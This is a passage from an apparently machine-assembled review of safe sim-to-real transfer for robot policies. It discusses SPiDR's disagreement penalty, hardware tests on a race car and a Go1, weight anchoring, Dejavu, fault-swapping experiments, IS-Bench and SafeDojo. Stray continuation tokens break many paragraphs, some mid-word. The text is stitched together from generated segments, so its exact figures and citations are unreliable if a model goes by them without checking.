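An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems then keeps the total of these larger costs within d. The paper calls the weight λ, but it is not the Lagrange multiplier λ, which training adjusts. In tests on three simulated tasks, eight simulators in step 2 were enough to keep the policy within budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

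Suppose four simulators predict the car's sideways speed in a gentle turn as 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 m/s. The variance is 0.0002, so with w = 10 it adds 0.002 to the step's cost. In a sharp turn they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. The variance is 0.05, which adds 0.5 to the step's cost even with no obstacle nearby.

The policy therefore learns to avoid moves whose outcome depends on unknown physics, whether or not they are dangerous. In a simulated task where a cart swings up and balances a pole, disagreement generally grew with the force of the action. It was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference in physics can decide which way the pole falls. A policy that avoids disagreement tends to act gently in all situations, a broader kind of caution than keeping a wider margin around boxes.

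If wv is always at least as large as the mismatch term in the bound, a policy that meets its budget under the penalised cost also meets it on the robot. But v doesn't reveal an error that all the simulators share, such as a missing brake delay, because the error doesn't make them disagree. The guarantee in *SPiDR* deals with this by assuming that the real robot is close to the randomized simulators and that the simulators' predictions never all coincide.

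SPiDR can still help when the simulators share an error. In a simulated version of the race-car task, all the training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within budget. That may be because hard driving makes the training simulators' predictions diverge and also makes tyres slip, so penalising the divergence also discouraged slipping.

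### The race car and the Go1

The physical car has to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The penalty for hitting an obstacle equals the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so ramming it brings a larger penalty than touching it. Each step outside the arena brings a penalty of 1. A motion-capture system measures the car's position and orientation, so poor perception is an unlikely cause of failure, although the car's speed is only estimated.

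The Go1 has to follow commands to walk forwards, backwards or sideways, or to turn, and every policy received the same sequences of commands. The cost is 1 at any time step when a joint is in the outer quarter of its range. The researchers chose this cost because a leg that swings too far can hit another leg before any joint reaches its mechanical limit, and because the robot measures its joint angles reliably.

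The researchers ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. The results in *SPiDR* were:

| Robot | Training | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot | Reward on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | Domain randomization | within budget | far over budget | lower than SPiDR's |
| Race car | SPiDR | within budget | within budget | higher |
| Go1 | Domain randomization | within budget | far over budget | down by a similar amount |
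| Go1 | SPiDR | within budget | within budget | down by a similar amount |

On the car, domain randomization did worse on both measures because the car often overshot the goal. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly and stopped in time. Overshooting looks more like a loss of skill than of caution, since the car was apparently trying to stop at the goal and couldn't. If so, the slower policies succeeded partly because slow driving takes less skill. This is a weakness of the design, because even on the same robot, a more cautious policy may also have an easier task.

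The Go1's results are easier to interpret. Its walking seems to have suffered about equally under both kinds of training, and SPiDR's policies kept the joints far enough inside their range that the extra error did no harm. This is only an inference, because following a speed command and keeping the joints away from their limits are different skills, and the reward measures only the first. The researchers also repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC, their usual learning algorithm. Again, domain randomization met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot.

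The researchers also tested RAMU, an earlier method that makes training pessimistic about errors in a single simulator. With RAMU's default settings, its policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR finished every trial without a fall. The researchers suspect that RAMU failed because it had no domain randomization, and suggest that combining the two might work. The pessimism in RAMU's training didn't make up for its policies' lack of skill at walking.

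SPiDR's policies might have met the budget on hardware only because they started from a lower cost in simulation. Comparing the rises in cost, as in the invented table, shows whether the rise was smaller too. The SPiDR paper makes this comparison for six simulated tasks, with policies trained on one version of each task and tested on an altered version in place of the real world. In one task, for instance, the test changed the length of a pole that had stayed fixed in training. In all six, cost rose more under domain randomization than under SPiDR. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces the rise as well as the starting cost, though only for simulated changes.

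### Varying the amount of caution

Testing only two levels of caution can't show whether cost falls steadily as caution increases, or how much caution is enough. *SPiDR* therefore tested penalty weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the physical car. At a weight of 45, the car stayed within its cost budget and still reached the goal. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, a weight of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength tested, though it reduced the reward somewhat.

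To choose the weight w, they first measure the typical size of v in simulation and pick weights that make wv about as large as an ordinary cost. They then try the largest of these weights on the real robot and reduce it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without any hardware data if the largest weight is large enough. But the final weight depends on hardware data, so its success is weaker evidence for zero-shot safety than the success of the first weight. Using the same few trials to choose a weight and to report its cost also tends to make the weight look safer than it is.

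A simpler way to add caution is to train with a smaller budget. This is equivalent to charging the same penalty at every step. A charge of k per step adds k/(1 − γ) to the discounted total, so

J_C(π) + k/(1 − γ) ≤ d is the same as J_C(π) ≤ d − k/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, adding 0.05 to the cost at every step effectively lowers the budget by 5. The researchers trained the race car with budgets of 7.5 and 0. These smaller budgets reduced the cost on the physical car, but neither brought it within the original limit.

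The failure at zero is weaker evidence against uniform caution than it looks, because the researchers attribute it partly to the solver, the algorithm that trains the policy to respect its budget. The solver never found a policy that met the zero budget in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a policy that did have zero cost there.

They also argue that a smaller budget spreads caution evenly, including over states where the simulator is accurate. A car trained this way might drive needlessly slowly on a straight and still not slow down enough for a bend. This is plausible and would explain why SPiDR did better, but a fairer test would use a solver that works at low budgets.

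Training on a wider range of simulators did not make up for leaving out the penalty either. In the simulated race-car task, the researchers widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy trained with domain randomization still exceeded the budget.

### Why extra caution does not reveal what went wrong

The car and Go1 results support the claim that extra margin can compensate for mismatch between simulation and hardware. They don't show that the domain-randomized policies became less cautious on hardware. Those policies ran with the same weights as in simulation, and the hardware results include their cost and reward but not the margins they aimed for.

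One might hope that training at more levels of caution would settle the question. The margin-and-scatter model shows why it won't if the team only counts violations. Suppose that the original policy passes 0.30 m from the line in simulation and a more cautious one passes at 0.50 m, both with a scatter of 0.10 m. Three faults could then affect both policies on the robot:

| Fault on the robot | Original policy: mean clearance | Crosses the line | Cautious policy: mean clearance | Crosses the line |
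|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter doubles | 0.30 m | 6.7% | 0.50 m | 0.62% |
| Clearance halves | 0.15 m | 6.7% | 0.25 m | 0.62% |
| Clearance is 0.15 m too small every time | 0.15 m | 6.7% | 0.35 m | 0.02% |

Robot A's scatter doubled, which is a loss of skill, and robot B's clearance halved, which could be a loss of caution. Both faults halve μ/σ whatever the margin, so a team couldn't distinguish the two faults by crossing rates even if it trained twenty policies with different margins.

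Training policies at several levels of caution is more useful when the team also measures clearances. The third fault, which could come from a crooked camera, reduces both policies' clearances by 0.15 m, while the second reduces the more cautious policy's clearance by more than the other's. The team couldn't tell these two faults apart by testing only the original policy. But even a clearance that halves at every level could come from a scanner fault rather than lost caution, since a scanner that reads every distance as twice its true length would have the same effect.

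Of the three senses of caution, the matched margin best fits what SPiDR adds, because its policies leave room in advance for errors that the simulators can't rule out. A domain-randomized policy that exceeds its budget on the robot didn't lose a margin matched to the robot's real errors, since it never had one.

### When the weights change after transfer

Caution can disappear from the policy itself if training continues on the robot. Josifovski and colleagues tested this on their KUKA arm with a method they call Safe Continual Domain Adaptation. They trained the policy in simulation, then adapted it on the physical arm to four targets in turn, using 100 episodes per target. For comparison, they adapted other copies of the same policy without the cost, without the method's limits on weight changes, or without either.

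To limit changes, they used a technique called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,sim)²

Here θ_i is one of the policy's weights, θ_i,sim is its value at the end of simulated training, and F_i measures how strongly the policy's choice of action in simulation depended on it. The policy can then change unimportant weights freely but pays for changing important ones. The four versions turned out as follows:

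| Adaptation trained on | Weights free to change | Important weights anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Slightly more reward, but the arm overshot and hit joint limits | Same |
| Reward and cost | Cost fell quickly, but performance on the other targets suffered | Cost fell more gradually, and performance on the other targets held up |

The arm was the same throughout, so the simulator's errors can't explain why the reward-only versions hit joint limits more often than the policy they started from. The policy learned to move faster on the real arm. This is the clearest case of lost caution in this section. Anchoring the weights didn't prevent it, which suggests that a policy can stay close to its old weights and still lose its caution if training no longer takes the cost into account.

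However, the gain in reward isn't good evidence that the arm got better at its task, because some of the gain may come from episodes that ended early at a joint limit, before the arm could lose more reward.

When the cost stayed in training, the arm moved more slowly near the target. It sometimes avoided the target entirely, because the target lay close to the second joint's limit. Its lower cost therefore came partly from doing less of the task. Josifovski and colleagues found that only the full method, with both the cost and the anchored weights, beat the unadapted policy on combined reward and cost over all four targets.

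They also tried the full method on a harder task, grasping a 5 cm box without hitting its stand. On the physical arm, adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 60% and reduced the average collision cost to zero. Both skill and safety improved, although the figures come from only five training runs.

A policy can also exceed its budget when it trains on the target system with the cost included. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compares ways of repeatedly updating a policy that starts out safe. All tests were simulated. For each of three tasks, the researchers used one simulator for training, which they deliberately made too optimistic, and another to stand in for the real world. They repeated every test with 20 random seeds.

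One method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), updated the policy directly in the stand-in for the real world. It earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. A gap between the two simulators can't explain these violations, because CPO trained in the same environment that measured its cost. Tangri and Calliess point out that CPO only limits how large a violation an update can cause, so in theory every updated policy could break the limit. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner earned reward for speed but incurred cost above 3.21 m/s, so a policy that went over the limit was trading safety for reward.

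SPiDR stayed within the limit on all three tasks but earned less reward than Dejavu, the method Tangri and Calliess propose. They also had to tune SPiDR's penalty separately for each task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPiDR, which used no data from the stand-in for the real world, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of that data on two of the tasks and 1 million on the third.

Dejavu trains each new policy in simulation and then estimates its cost on the target system without running it there. It reweights the costs from recorded runs of the current, safe policy by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely to take the sequence of actions that led to a collision, that collision counts double. Dejavu deploys the new policy only if a statistical upper bound on its cost is below the limit. The experiments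 used settings that limited the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy to at most 10%, however many updates there were.

The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but the test then needs more data. Tangri and Calliess show that a new policy is sure to have a margin below the real limit only if its simulated budget was tighter than that limit by more than the gap between simulation and reality. The test also assumes that the real system doesn't change over time, so brake wear could invalidate it. And it needs recorded runs from a policy that is already safe on the robot, which a team moving its first policy out of simulation doesn't have.

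## Experiments that replace sensing, physics or control one at a time

Training policies at different levels of caution shows how much extra margin helps, but not why the robot needs it. To find the cause, a team can keep one policy's weights fixed and restore the sensing, physics or control it had in simulation, one at a time. Poor sensing caused the rise in violations if they fall back to the simulated level once the wheeled robot receives accurate positions, but not if they barely change.

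Since the policy's weights don't change, any real rise in violations comes from the observations, the effects of the commands or the room, and restoring all three has to bring back the old rate. This is true whether the robot lost skill or caution, so after a swap identifies the part that changed, the team still has to decide which kind of failure the change caused.

### Four swaps

| What the team changes | What stays the same | Result that points to this ingredient |
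|---|---|---|
| Positions from motion capture replace onboard sensing | Motors, brakes, floor | Violations on the robot fall to the simulated level |
| Measured delay, friction and motor response go into the simulator | Simulated sensing | Violations in simulation rise to the robot's level |
| A better low-level controller carries out the same commands | Onboard sensing | Violations on the robot fall to the simulated level |
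| The policy receives an explicit statement of the hazard | Motors, brakes, other inputs | Violations on the robot fall to the simulated level |

Motion capture uses cameras around the room to track markers on the robot and the boxes. VIA's navigation policy takes laser distances as input, which a computer could calculate from the tracked positions. If the Jackal's collision rate then fell from 8.0% to near the simulated 1.7%, sensing would be responsible for the gap. A rate still near 8% would suggest that the cause was the brakes, the motors or the Jackal's larger body.

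The substitute should be only as good as the simulated sensor. Near-perfect positions might reduce robot B's scatter enough to make up for its lost margin, and the team would wrongly conclude that sensing had been the problem. Adding the simulator's sensor noise to the tracked positions avoids this.

If the policy works from camera images, the team can render an artificial view of the room from the tracked positions and change how the boxes look. Suppose violations stay high when the view shows white boxes in exactly the right places, and drop when it shows the same boxes in brown. In that case, the swap restored an observation, but the robot had lost caution, like the policy that left room only for brown boxes.

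Delay, friction and motor response are easier to change in the simulator than on the robot. The team measures each quantity on the hardware, adds it to the simulator and runs the same policy there. The measurements should come from separate tests, such as timing the brakes on an empty floor. If the team instead adjusts the values until the simulator's violation rate matches the robot's, many combinations of delay and friction may produce the same rate.

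Some of these quantities are also hard to measure reliably. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that motor torque scales with battery voltage, which depends on the load and the battery's temperature and age. Measurements taken with a full battery may no longer be accurate an hour later.

The low-level controller is the program that turns a command such as "half a metre per second" into motor currents. Replacing it with a more accurate one doesn't change how the policy responds to each observation. If violations persist, control may still be the cause, because a weak battery limits the motor's torque no matter which controller is used.

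Researchers who test automated cars already mix real and simulated parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes a physical control computer that processes simulated observations and a real vehicle that drives among virtual cars. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes a perception gap from an actuation gap and describes two set-ups that reduce them. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car typically moves in response to simulated sensor readings. Mixed-reality testing inserts simulated objects into real camera and laser data.

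These set-ups exist to make tests more realistic, but comparing their results also shows the effect of replacing one component at a time. If violations rise when a real car replaces the simulated one while the sensor readings remain artificial, the cause is in actuation, but if they rise only when real sensors replace the artificial readings, it is in perception.

### Dividing the blame between two faults

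Often more than one thing has gone wrong. With invented numbers, let violations be 2% in simulation and 10% on the robot. The team fixes sensing and control separately and together:

| | Control as it is | Control fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing as it is | 10% | 7% |
| Sensing fixed | 6% | 2% |

The move to hardware added 8 percentage points. If the team fixes sensing first, sensing accounts for 4 points (10 to 6) and control for 4 (6 to 2). If it fixes control first, control accounts for 3 points (10 to 7) and sensing for 5 (7 to 2). Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.5 points to sensing and 3.5 to control, which add up to 8.

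The order of the repairs matters because the faults interact. Separately, the two repairs remove 4 and 3 points, but together they remove 8. If repairs never cause new violations, either fault alone must be enough to cause a violation in some runs. For example, the scanner may place a box too far away in a run where the robot also brakes too late to avoid it, so fixing only one fault doesn't prevent the violation.

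One fault can also increase the effect of another. In the margin-and-scatter model, late brakes that reduce clearance by 5 cm add about half a percentage point to the violation rate if the scatter is still 0.10 m. If the scatter has already doubled, the same brakes add nearly 4 points, from 6.7% to 10.6%. The increase attributed to the brakes is therefore about eight times as large when they are introduced after the extra scatter as when they are introduced before it.

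Repairing one part can change how well another works. Aljalbout and colleagues define the perception gap as the average difference between simulated and real sensor readings over the situations that occur in reality. Better control changes those situations. If it keeps the robot out of corners where its scanner performs poorly, for example, the perception gap shrinks even though the scanner is unchanged.

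Vehicle-in-the-loop testing allows only one of the two orders of replacement. With the numbers above, it would go from full simulation (2%) to real motion with simulated sensing (6%) and then to the real road (10%), so control and sensing would each be assigned 4 percentage points. The other order requires real sensing with simulated motion, which is hard to build because the real sensors would have to move through the world exactly as the simulated car does.

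The average over orders is called the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to explain why a machine-learning model does worse in one environment than in another. The players are the separate mechanisms that generate the data. For each set of mechanisms, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much performance would change if only those mechanisms changed. An earlier paper, *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), divided up a change in the data itself. Zhang and colleagues divide up the change in performance instead, because a large shift in the data may have no effect on performance or may even improve it.

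Their method needs samples only from the two environments. It estimates the combinations in between by reweighting the samples, but to do that it has to know which variables influence which. They show why with a model that predicts y as φ times x. In one world, y causes x and the mean of y shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, x causes y and the mean of x shifts by the same amount. The average squared error changes by

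(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

in both worlds, so the error can't show which mechanism changed. The method also assumes that the mechanisms shift independently and that every variable is observable.

A robot team can avoid most of these assumptions by running each combination of faults, but four possible faults make 16 combinations, or 1,600 runs at 100 runs each. Even separating two faults takes many runs. In the example, sensing accounts for 1 percentage point more than control, which is also the difference between the 6% and 7% rates. With 100 runs in each condition, that difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The team would need about 4,900 runs in each of those two conditions for the difference to equal two standard errors.

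The averages are useful for summarising how much each fault contributed to the whole rise, but they are usually the wrong numbers for choosing repairs. A team that can make only one repair should compare 6% with 7%. A team that has already replaced the controller should use the 5-point improvement it would get from better sensing, rather than the average.

If fixing both faults had left violations at 5%, the team would have missed another cause for the remaining 3 points. For example, the laboratory might have narrower gaps than the simulated room, or its boxes might be a different colour.

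### When the policy misjudges the physics

Some policies estimate the physics while they run, so a team can study the effect of better physical knowledge without changing the robot. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a policy that receives its usual observations and a context, which is a short list of numbers summarising the environment's physics. A separate network infers the context from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, action, next state, reward and cost. With few recorded steps, the estimate can be far off, and the policy may choose actions that suit a lighter robot or a stickier floor.

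Han and Feng derive a limit on how much this can cost:

J_C(π) ≤ d + L_c ε

Here ε is the average distance between the inferred context and the correct one, and L_c is the most the expected cost can change per unit of that distance. If the policy would stay within the budget d when acting on the correct context, an error in the context can add at most L_c ε to the expected cost. For example, if d is 10, L_c is 4 and ε is 0.5, the expected cost could reach 12. If more data reduces ε to 0.1, that limit falls to 10.4. The extra cost here comes from errors in the policy's estimate of the physics, whereas in the bound from *SPiDR* it comes from the simulator's errors.

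That makes it a loss of skill, but extra caution can compensate for it. Han and Feng also have the policy evaluate each action by the worst part of its range of predicted costs, rather than the whole range, and adjust the action accordingly. If this lowers the expected cost by at least L_c ε, the policy stays within the budget. The policy gradually becomes less cautious as the estimate of the physics improves.

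They tested the method on a navigation task from Safety Gym with a cost budget of 10. Simulators with altered mass, damping and motor gearing stood in for the real world:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, no context | 83.2 | 35.9 |
| Context, no extra caution | 54.2 | 10.1 |
| Context and extra caution | 49.6 | 8.9 |

Inferring the physics seems to account for most of the reduction in cost. However, the policies in the first two rows have different weights. The one with context earned less reward even in training (35 versus 61) at about the same cost, so it may simply have learned to move more carefully.

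Following a single policy over time gives a cleaner comparison. With the extra caution switched off, the policy's cost started above the budget and gradually fell as it collected more steps, though its weights never changed. This is good evidence that misjudged physics caused the early violations, at least in simulation. The bound assumes the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators. Some test environments fell outside that range, with up to twice the normal mass, against at most 1.5 times in training, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover those results.

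### Situations the policy cannot tell apart

If a policy's observations don't distinguish between situations that require different actions, no amount of data helps. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the policy can't distinguish an ambulance from any other big white vehicle, so the car drives on when it should pull over.

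Better control wouldn't help, because the car already carries out its commands accurately. A stiffer penalty for blocking ambulances wouldn't help either, because no ambulance appeared in training and the policy has no input that distinguishes one. The failure therefore doesn't show a lack of caution or poor control. If task skill includes perception, the car does lack a skill, but its designers gave it no chance to learn that skill.

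Han and Feng prove that when two environments look identical at some moment but require different actions, any policy must lose reward in at least one of them. If the wrong action loses at least δ, a policy that picks the right action for the first environment with probability p loses at least (1 − p)δ there and at least pδ in the second, so it loses at least δ/2 in one of them. They add that the policy can't avoid unsafe actions in both environments either.

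Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an observation a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation. They look for blind spots as follows:

1. An oracle, which is a person or a system with better sensors, watches the policy act and labels each action acceptable or unacceptable. Alternatively, the oracle does the task itself, and the system notes where the policy would have acted differently.
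2. A statistical method combines conflicting labels for the same observation and estimates how noisy they are.
3. A classifier learns to predict how likely any observation is to be a blind spot, including observations that nobody labelled.
4. When the agent later meets an observation with a high enough probability, it asks for help.

One unacceptable action proves that an observation is a blind spot, but even a hundred acceptable ones don't prove that it is safe, because the next white vehicle may be an ambulance. The classifier also depends on a visible clue that tends to accompany the danger, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

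Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, not on a physical robot. In one, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the version standing in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right side of the screen is bad, and the agent can't see which. They scored the classifier from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more blind spots and raising fewer false alarms. With an oracle that objected only to seriously bad actions, the classifier scored 0.52 on new observations when the oracle corrected the agent, but 0.27 when the system just compared the agent's actions with the oracle's.

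The comparison did worse partly because a good player moves away from bad fruit early and is rarely seen directly beneath it. For the same reason, recordings of a careful human driver are poor data for finding a robot's blind spots. Even with these imperfect classifiers, agents that asked for help at suspected blind spots did so fairly rarely and earned more reward than agents that never asked.

### Stating the hazard outright

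The car's policy has no input through which anyone could tell it about the ambulance, but a robot that takes instructions in words does. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 161 simulated household tasks with 388 hazards. At each step, the model looks at images of the room and chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening, wiping or switching something on. The simulator carries out the chosen skill, so the model doesn't have to control the movement.

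Each hazard comes with a safety condition and a moment when it applies. For example, the agent has to move an oil bottle off the stove before lighting it and turn off the burner afterwards. Lu and colleagues ran the same tasks with three kinds of prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested:

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Safety conditions met |
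|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder to consider hazards | 81.3% | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| Instruction to identify risks before planning | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.1% |
| The exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 91.2% |

Only 42% of the tasks that GPT-4o completed were safe when the prompt included the general reminder, compared with 89% when it included the exact conditions. The model completed almost as many tasks with the exact conditions. Lu and colleagues conclude that it was limited mainly by failing to recognise risks, since it could usually deal with the hazards it was told about.

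That conclusion fits the stronger models better than the weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini completed 57.5% of tasks with the general reminder but only 30.0% with the exact conditions, and its safe completions fell from 22.5% to 15.0%. It apparently couldn't plan well enough to satisfy the extra conditions and finish the task. Much stronger models have come out since, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

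The prompt with the exact conditions also changes two things at once, because it both identifies the hazard and instructs the model to deal with it. A model that had detected the oil bottle but ignored it might improve as much as one that had not detected it.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They kept the general reminder and added an accurate description of the room's initial layout, which gave the model facts without telling it what to do about them. Both safe completions and precautions before risky steps increased considerably. Lu and colleagues worry that the description leaks clues about the hazards. This is a drawback in a benchmark, but an experiment that replaces sensing has to supply such information, and the result supports their view that recognition was the problem. Drawing boxes around the visible objects also helped, raising the share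 of hazards that Gemini 2.5 Pro could name from 47.8% to 65.7%.

### Is recognising a hazard skill or caution?

On one view, caution is a skill because it consists of perception and prediction. The robot has to see the oil bottle and predict that it could catch fire. If it can't, a higher penalty for fires won't help, but better information may solve the problem, as the layout descriptions in IS-Bench did.

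The other answer is that looking for hazards is part of being careful. Looking takes time that could go to the task, and we would call a cook careless for lighting a stove without checking it, even if the cook would have spotted the bottle at a glance. GPT-4o's results partly fit this answer. When asked to name the hazards before planning, it identified 53% of them. With only the general reminder, it took the required precaution before a risky step 17% of the time. Telling it to identify risks first raised this to 45%, but it completed fewer tasks.

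These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 53% also covers hazards that arise after a step and some that the simulator can't check. The instruction didn't increase the number of tasks completed safely, so the drop in completed tasks may partly reflect disrupted planning rather than a deliberate trade of completion for safety.

To tell a lack of caution from a lack of skill, it seems reasonable to check whether the agent can recognise the hazard in the same images when asked to look. If it can, it lacked caution, because it had the skill and didn't use it; otherwise it lacked the skill. GPT-4o had both problems on this test, since it missed nearly half of the hazards even when asked. A navigation policy can't answer questions, so a team would have to retrain it on the same observations with a higher penalty and see whether it learns to react to the hazard.

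## The argument that most robot caution is skill

A policy that keeps to its constraints in simulation may look careful only because it is precise. A robot that always ends up within a centimetre of where it aimed will rarely touch a box, even if it has never learned to give up a second of travel time to stay clear of one. If such a robot starts hitting boxes in the laboratory, it can't have lost its caution, because it never learned to trade speed for safety.

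### The steps of the argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most constraints on robots are physical: don't hit things, don't fall over, don't overload a motor.
2. Meeting a physical constraint takes accurate perception and control.
3. The ordinary task reward often pays for that accuracy already, because a robot that crashes or drops things tends to fail at its task.
4. So a policy with a low cost may have learned precision without learning to give anything up.

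Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) give some support to the first two steps in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field. They list physical harm first among the differences between robot models and chatbots. They also point out that one perception failure can spread through a long sequence of actions, so robustness becomes a matter of safety as well as performance. They don't claim that most constraints are physical, but benchmarks are consistent with that claim. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) score simulated robot arms on eight kinds of violation, all physical. However, benchmarks favour what a simulator can measure, so they may exaggerate the share of constraints that are physical.

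The third step has mixed support. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a way to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), explains that collisions in its obstacle tasks can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target out of place, so avoiding them helps with the task. But it also calls task progress and collision avoidance "inherently conflicting objectives". Both can be true, since a hard knock may ruin a grasp while a light brush against a box saves time.

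Step 4 is an inference from the other three steps, and none of these works draws it. It is worded with "may" because steps 1 to 3 show only that precision could explain a low cost. The argument would be stronger if training on task reward alone reduced violations, or if policies trained on cost gave up no task reward.

### Training that improved safety and success together

In SafeDojo, the policy practises inside a learned video model instead of on a robot. One round of training works like this:

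1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of actions from the same image and instruction.
2. The video model predicts what the camera would see during each sequence.
3. One network scores the predicted images for task progress, which gives the reward r. Another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step, and the average over the 16 riskiest steps is the cost c.
4. Training makes a sequence more likely if its score A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

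The score is

A = (r − r̄)/s_r − η(c − c̄)/s_c

where r̄ and c̄ are the averages over the 16 sequences, s_r and s_c are the standard deviations, and η is the Lagrange multiplier for a cost budget of 0.2. With η at its starting value of 0.2, a sequence one standard deviation above average on progress keeps a positive score until its cost is five standard deviations above average. The initial price of contact is therefore low.

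The SafeDojo researchers compared their method with several others, including SafeVLA, the earlier multiplier-based method that also served as a comparison for ShieldVLA. All started from the same model, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The test was SafeLIBERO, where a simulated arm moves household objects past an obstacle. These are averages over the 16 tasks with the obstacle close to the target:

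| Further training | Task success | Episodes without a collision | Successes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 63.9% | 75% |
| PPO (reward only) | 54.1% | 61.4% | 74% |
| WMPO (reward only) | 60.6% | 64.4% | 74% |
| WoVR (reward only) | 50.6% | 59.5% | 74% |
| SafeVLA (reward and cost) | 54.3% | 71.3% | 83% |
| SafeDojo (reward and cost) | 64.5% | 72.8% | 83% |

Both methods that used a cost made the policy safer and more successful than it was at the start, so on average neither seems to have traded task success for safety. SafeDojo's final policy was also well within its budget, with an average predicted cost of 0.101. When a constraint has that much slack, its optimal multiplier is zero. The actual multiplier takes time to reach that value, falling by about 0.005 per update at that cost, but it would drop from 0.2 to zero in 40 updates. All this fits the idea that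 the policy learned to move well without giving anything up.

The reward-only rows are a problem for step 3. WMPO raised task success by 8.5 points but collision-free episodes by only 0.5. If the task reward already encouraged collision avoidance, the gain should have been larger. The share of successes without a collision barely changed under any of the three reward-only methods. The pattern was weaker when the obstacle stood farther from the target. In that setting, WoVR avoided collisions in 88% of its successes, about the same as SafeVLA and SafeDojo.

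The researchers then tested all the methods on physical Franka arms, with a box in the way. There were five tasks and ten trials of each, so every method had 50 trials:

| Further training | Successes | Successes without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| PPO (reward only) | 18 | 7 |
| WMPO (reward only) | 26 | 9 |
| WoVR (reward only) | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA (reward and cost) | 20 | 18 |
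| SafeDojo (reward and cost) | 38 | 35 |

WoVR's training more than tripled the number of successes, but in two thirds of them the arm touched the box. SafeVLA succeeded less often, but the arm touched the box in only 2 of its 20 successes. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few trials. It is good evidence that getting better at a task doesn't by itself teach a physical robot to avoid collisions.

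It is weaker evidence of caution, since training on a cost may simply have taught the arm to steer around boxes. The results also don't include contacts during failed trials, so the total collision rates are unknown. The transfer wasn't zero-shot, because adaptation to the real robot used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

A smaller experiment in *SafeDojo* varied the starting value of η on one simulated task. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased success from 46% to 74% and safe success from 38% to 58%. At 0.6, success fell to 36% and safe success to 26%. Apparently, a moderate penalty helped the arm avoid collisions that would have made it fail, while a heavy one interfered with learning the task. The heavy penalty didn't make the arm more careful either, since the share of successes without a collision was no higher at 0.6 than at 0.1.

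### Do more capable models behave more safely?

A similar argument exists for language models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many of the safety benchmarks used for these models track general capability, so a higher safety score may only mean that a model is more capable. Later results are less uniform for systems that act rather than only answer questions.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safactory* (2025), a platform for testing and training AI agents, compares task completion with safety in several settings:

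| Setting | Pattern across models |
|---|---|
| Simulated households | All models have low completion and low safety |
| Android phone | More capable models are generally safer |
| Desktop computer | Some models complete more tasks but take more risks, while others do the reverse |
| Using external tools | Most models have high completion, but safety is low |

The household result fits the idea that the models were too unskilled to be safe. But it can't show that safety improves with skill, because the models all cluster at the bottom, with no skilled model for comparison. The platform also uses one simulated household environment to study safe behaviour and another to study task completion, so the two scores may not describe the same tasks. Capability and safety are related differently in each of the other three settings. The finding about language models therefore can't be assumed to hold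 for robots.

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested household planning using an extended version of the IS-Bench set-up. GPT-5 completed 65.8% of tasks and InternVL3.5 completed 13.7%, yet each avoided every hazard in 30.4% of tasks. The simulator carried out the movements, so clumsy motor control can't explain GPT-5's violations.

However, GPT-5's better planning did make it safer during tasks, where it met 49% of the safety conditions that applied, compared with 9% for InternVL3.5. Both models met about 45% of the conditions that applied at the end, such as leaving the stove off. Newer models may do better, but these two show that one model can complete far more tasks than another and still have the same overall safety rate.

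Li and colleagues also tested three VLAs that control a simulated arm directly:

| Model | Task success | Safe episodes | Successes that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 58% |
| OpenVLA | 49.8% | 58.5% | 60% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.9% | 53.0% | 62% |

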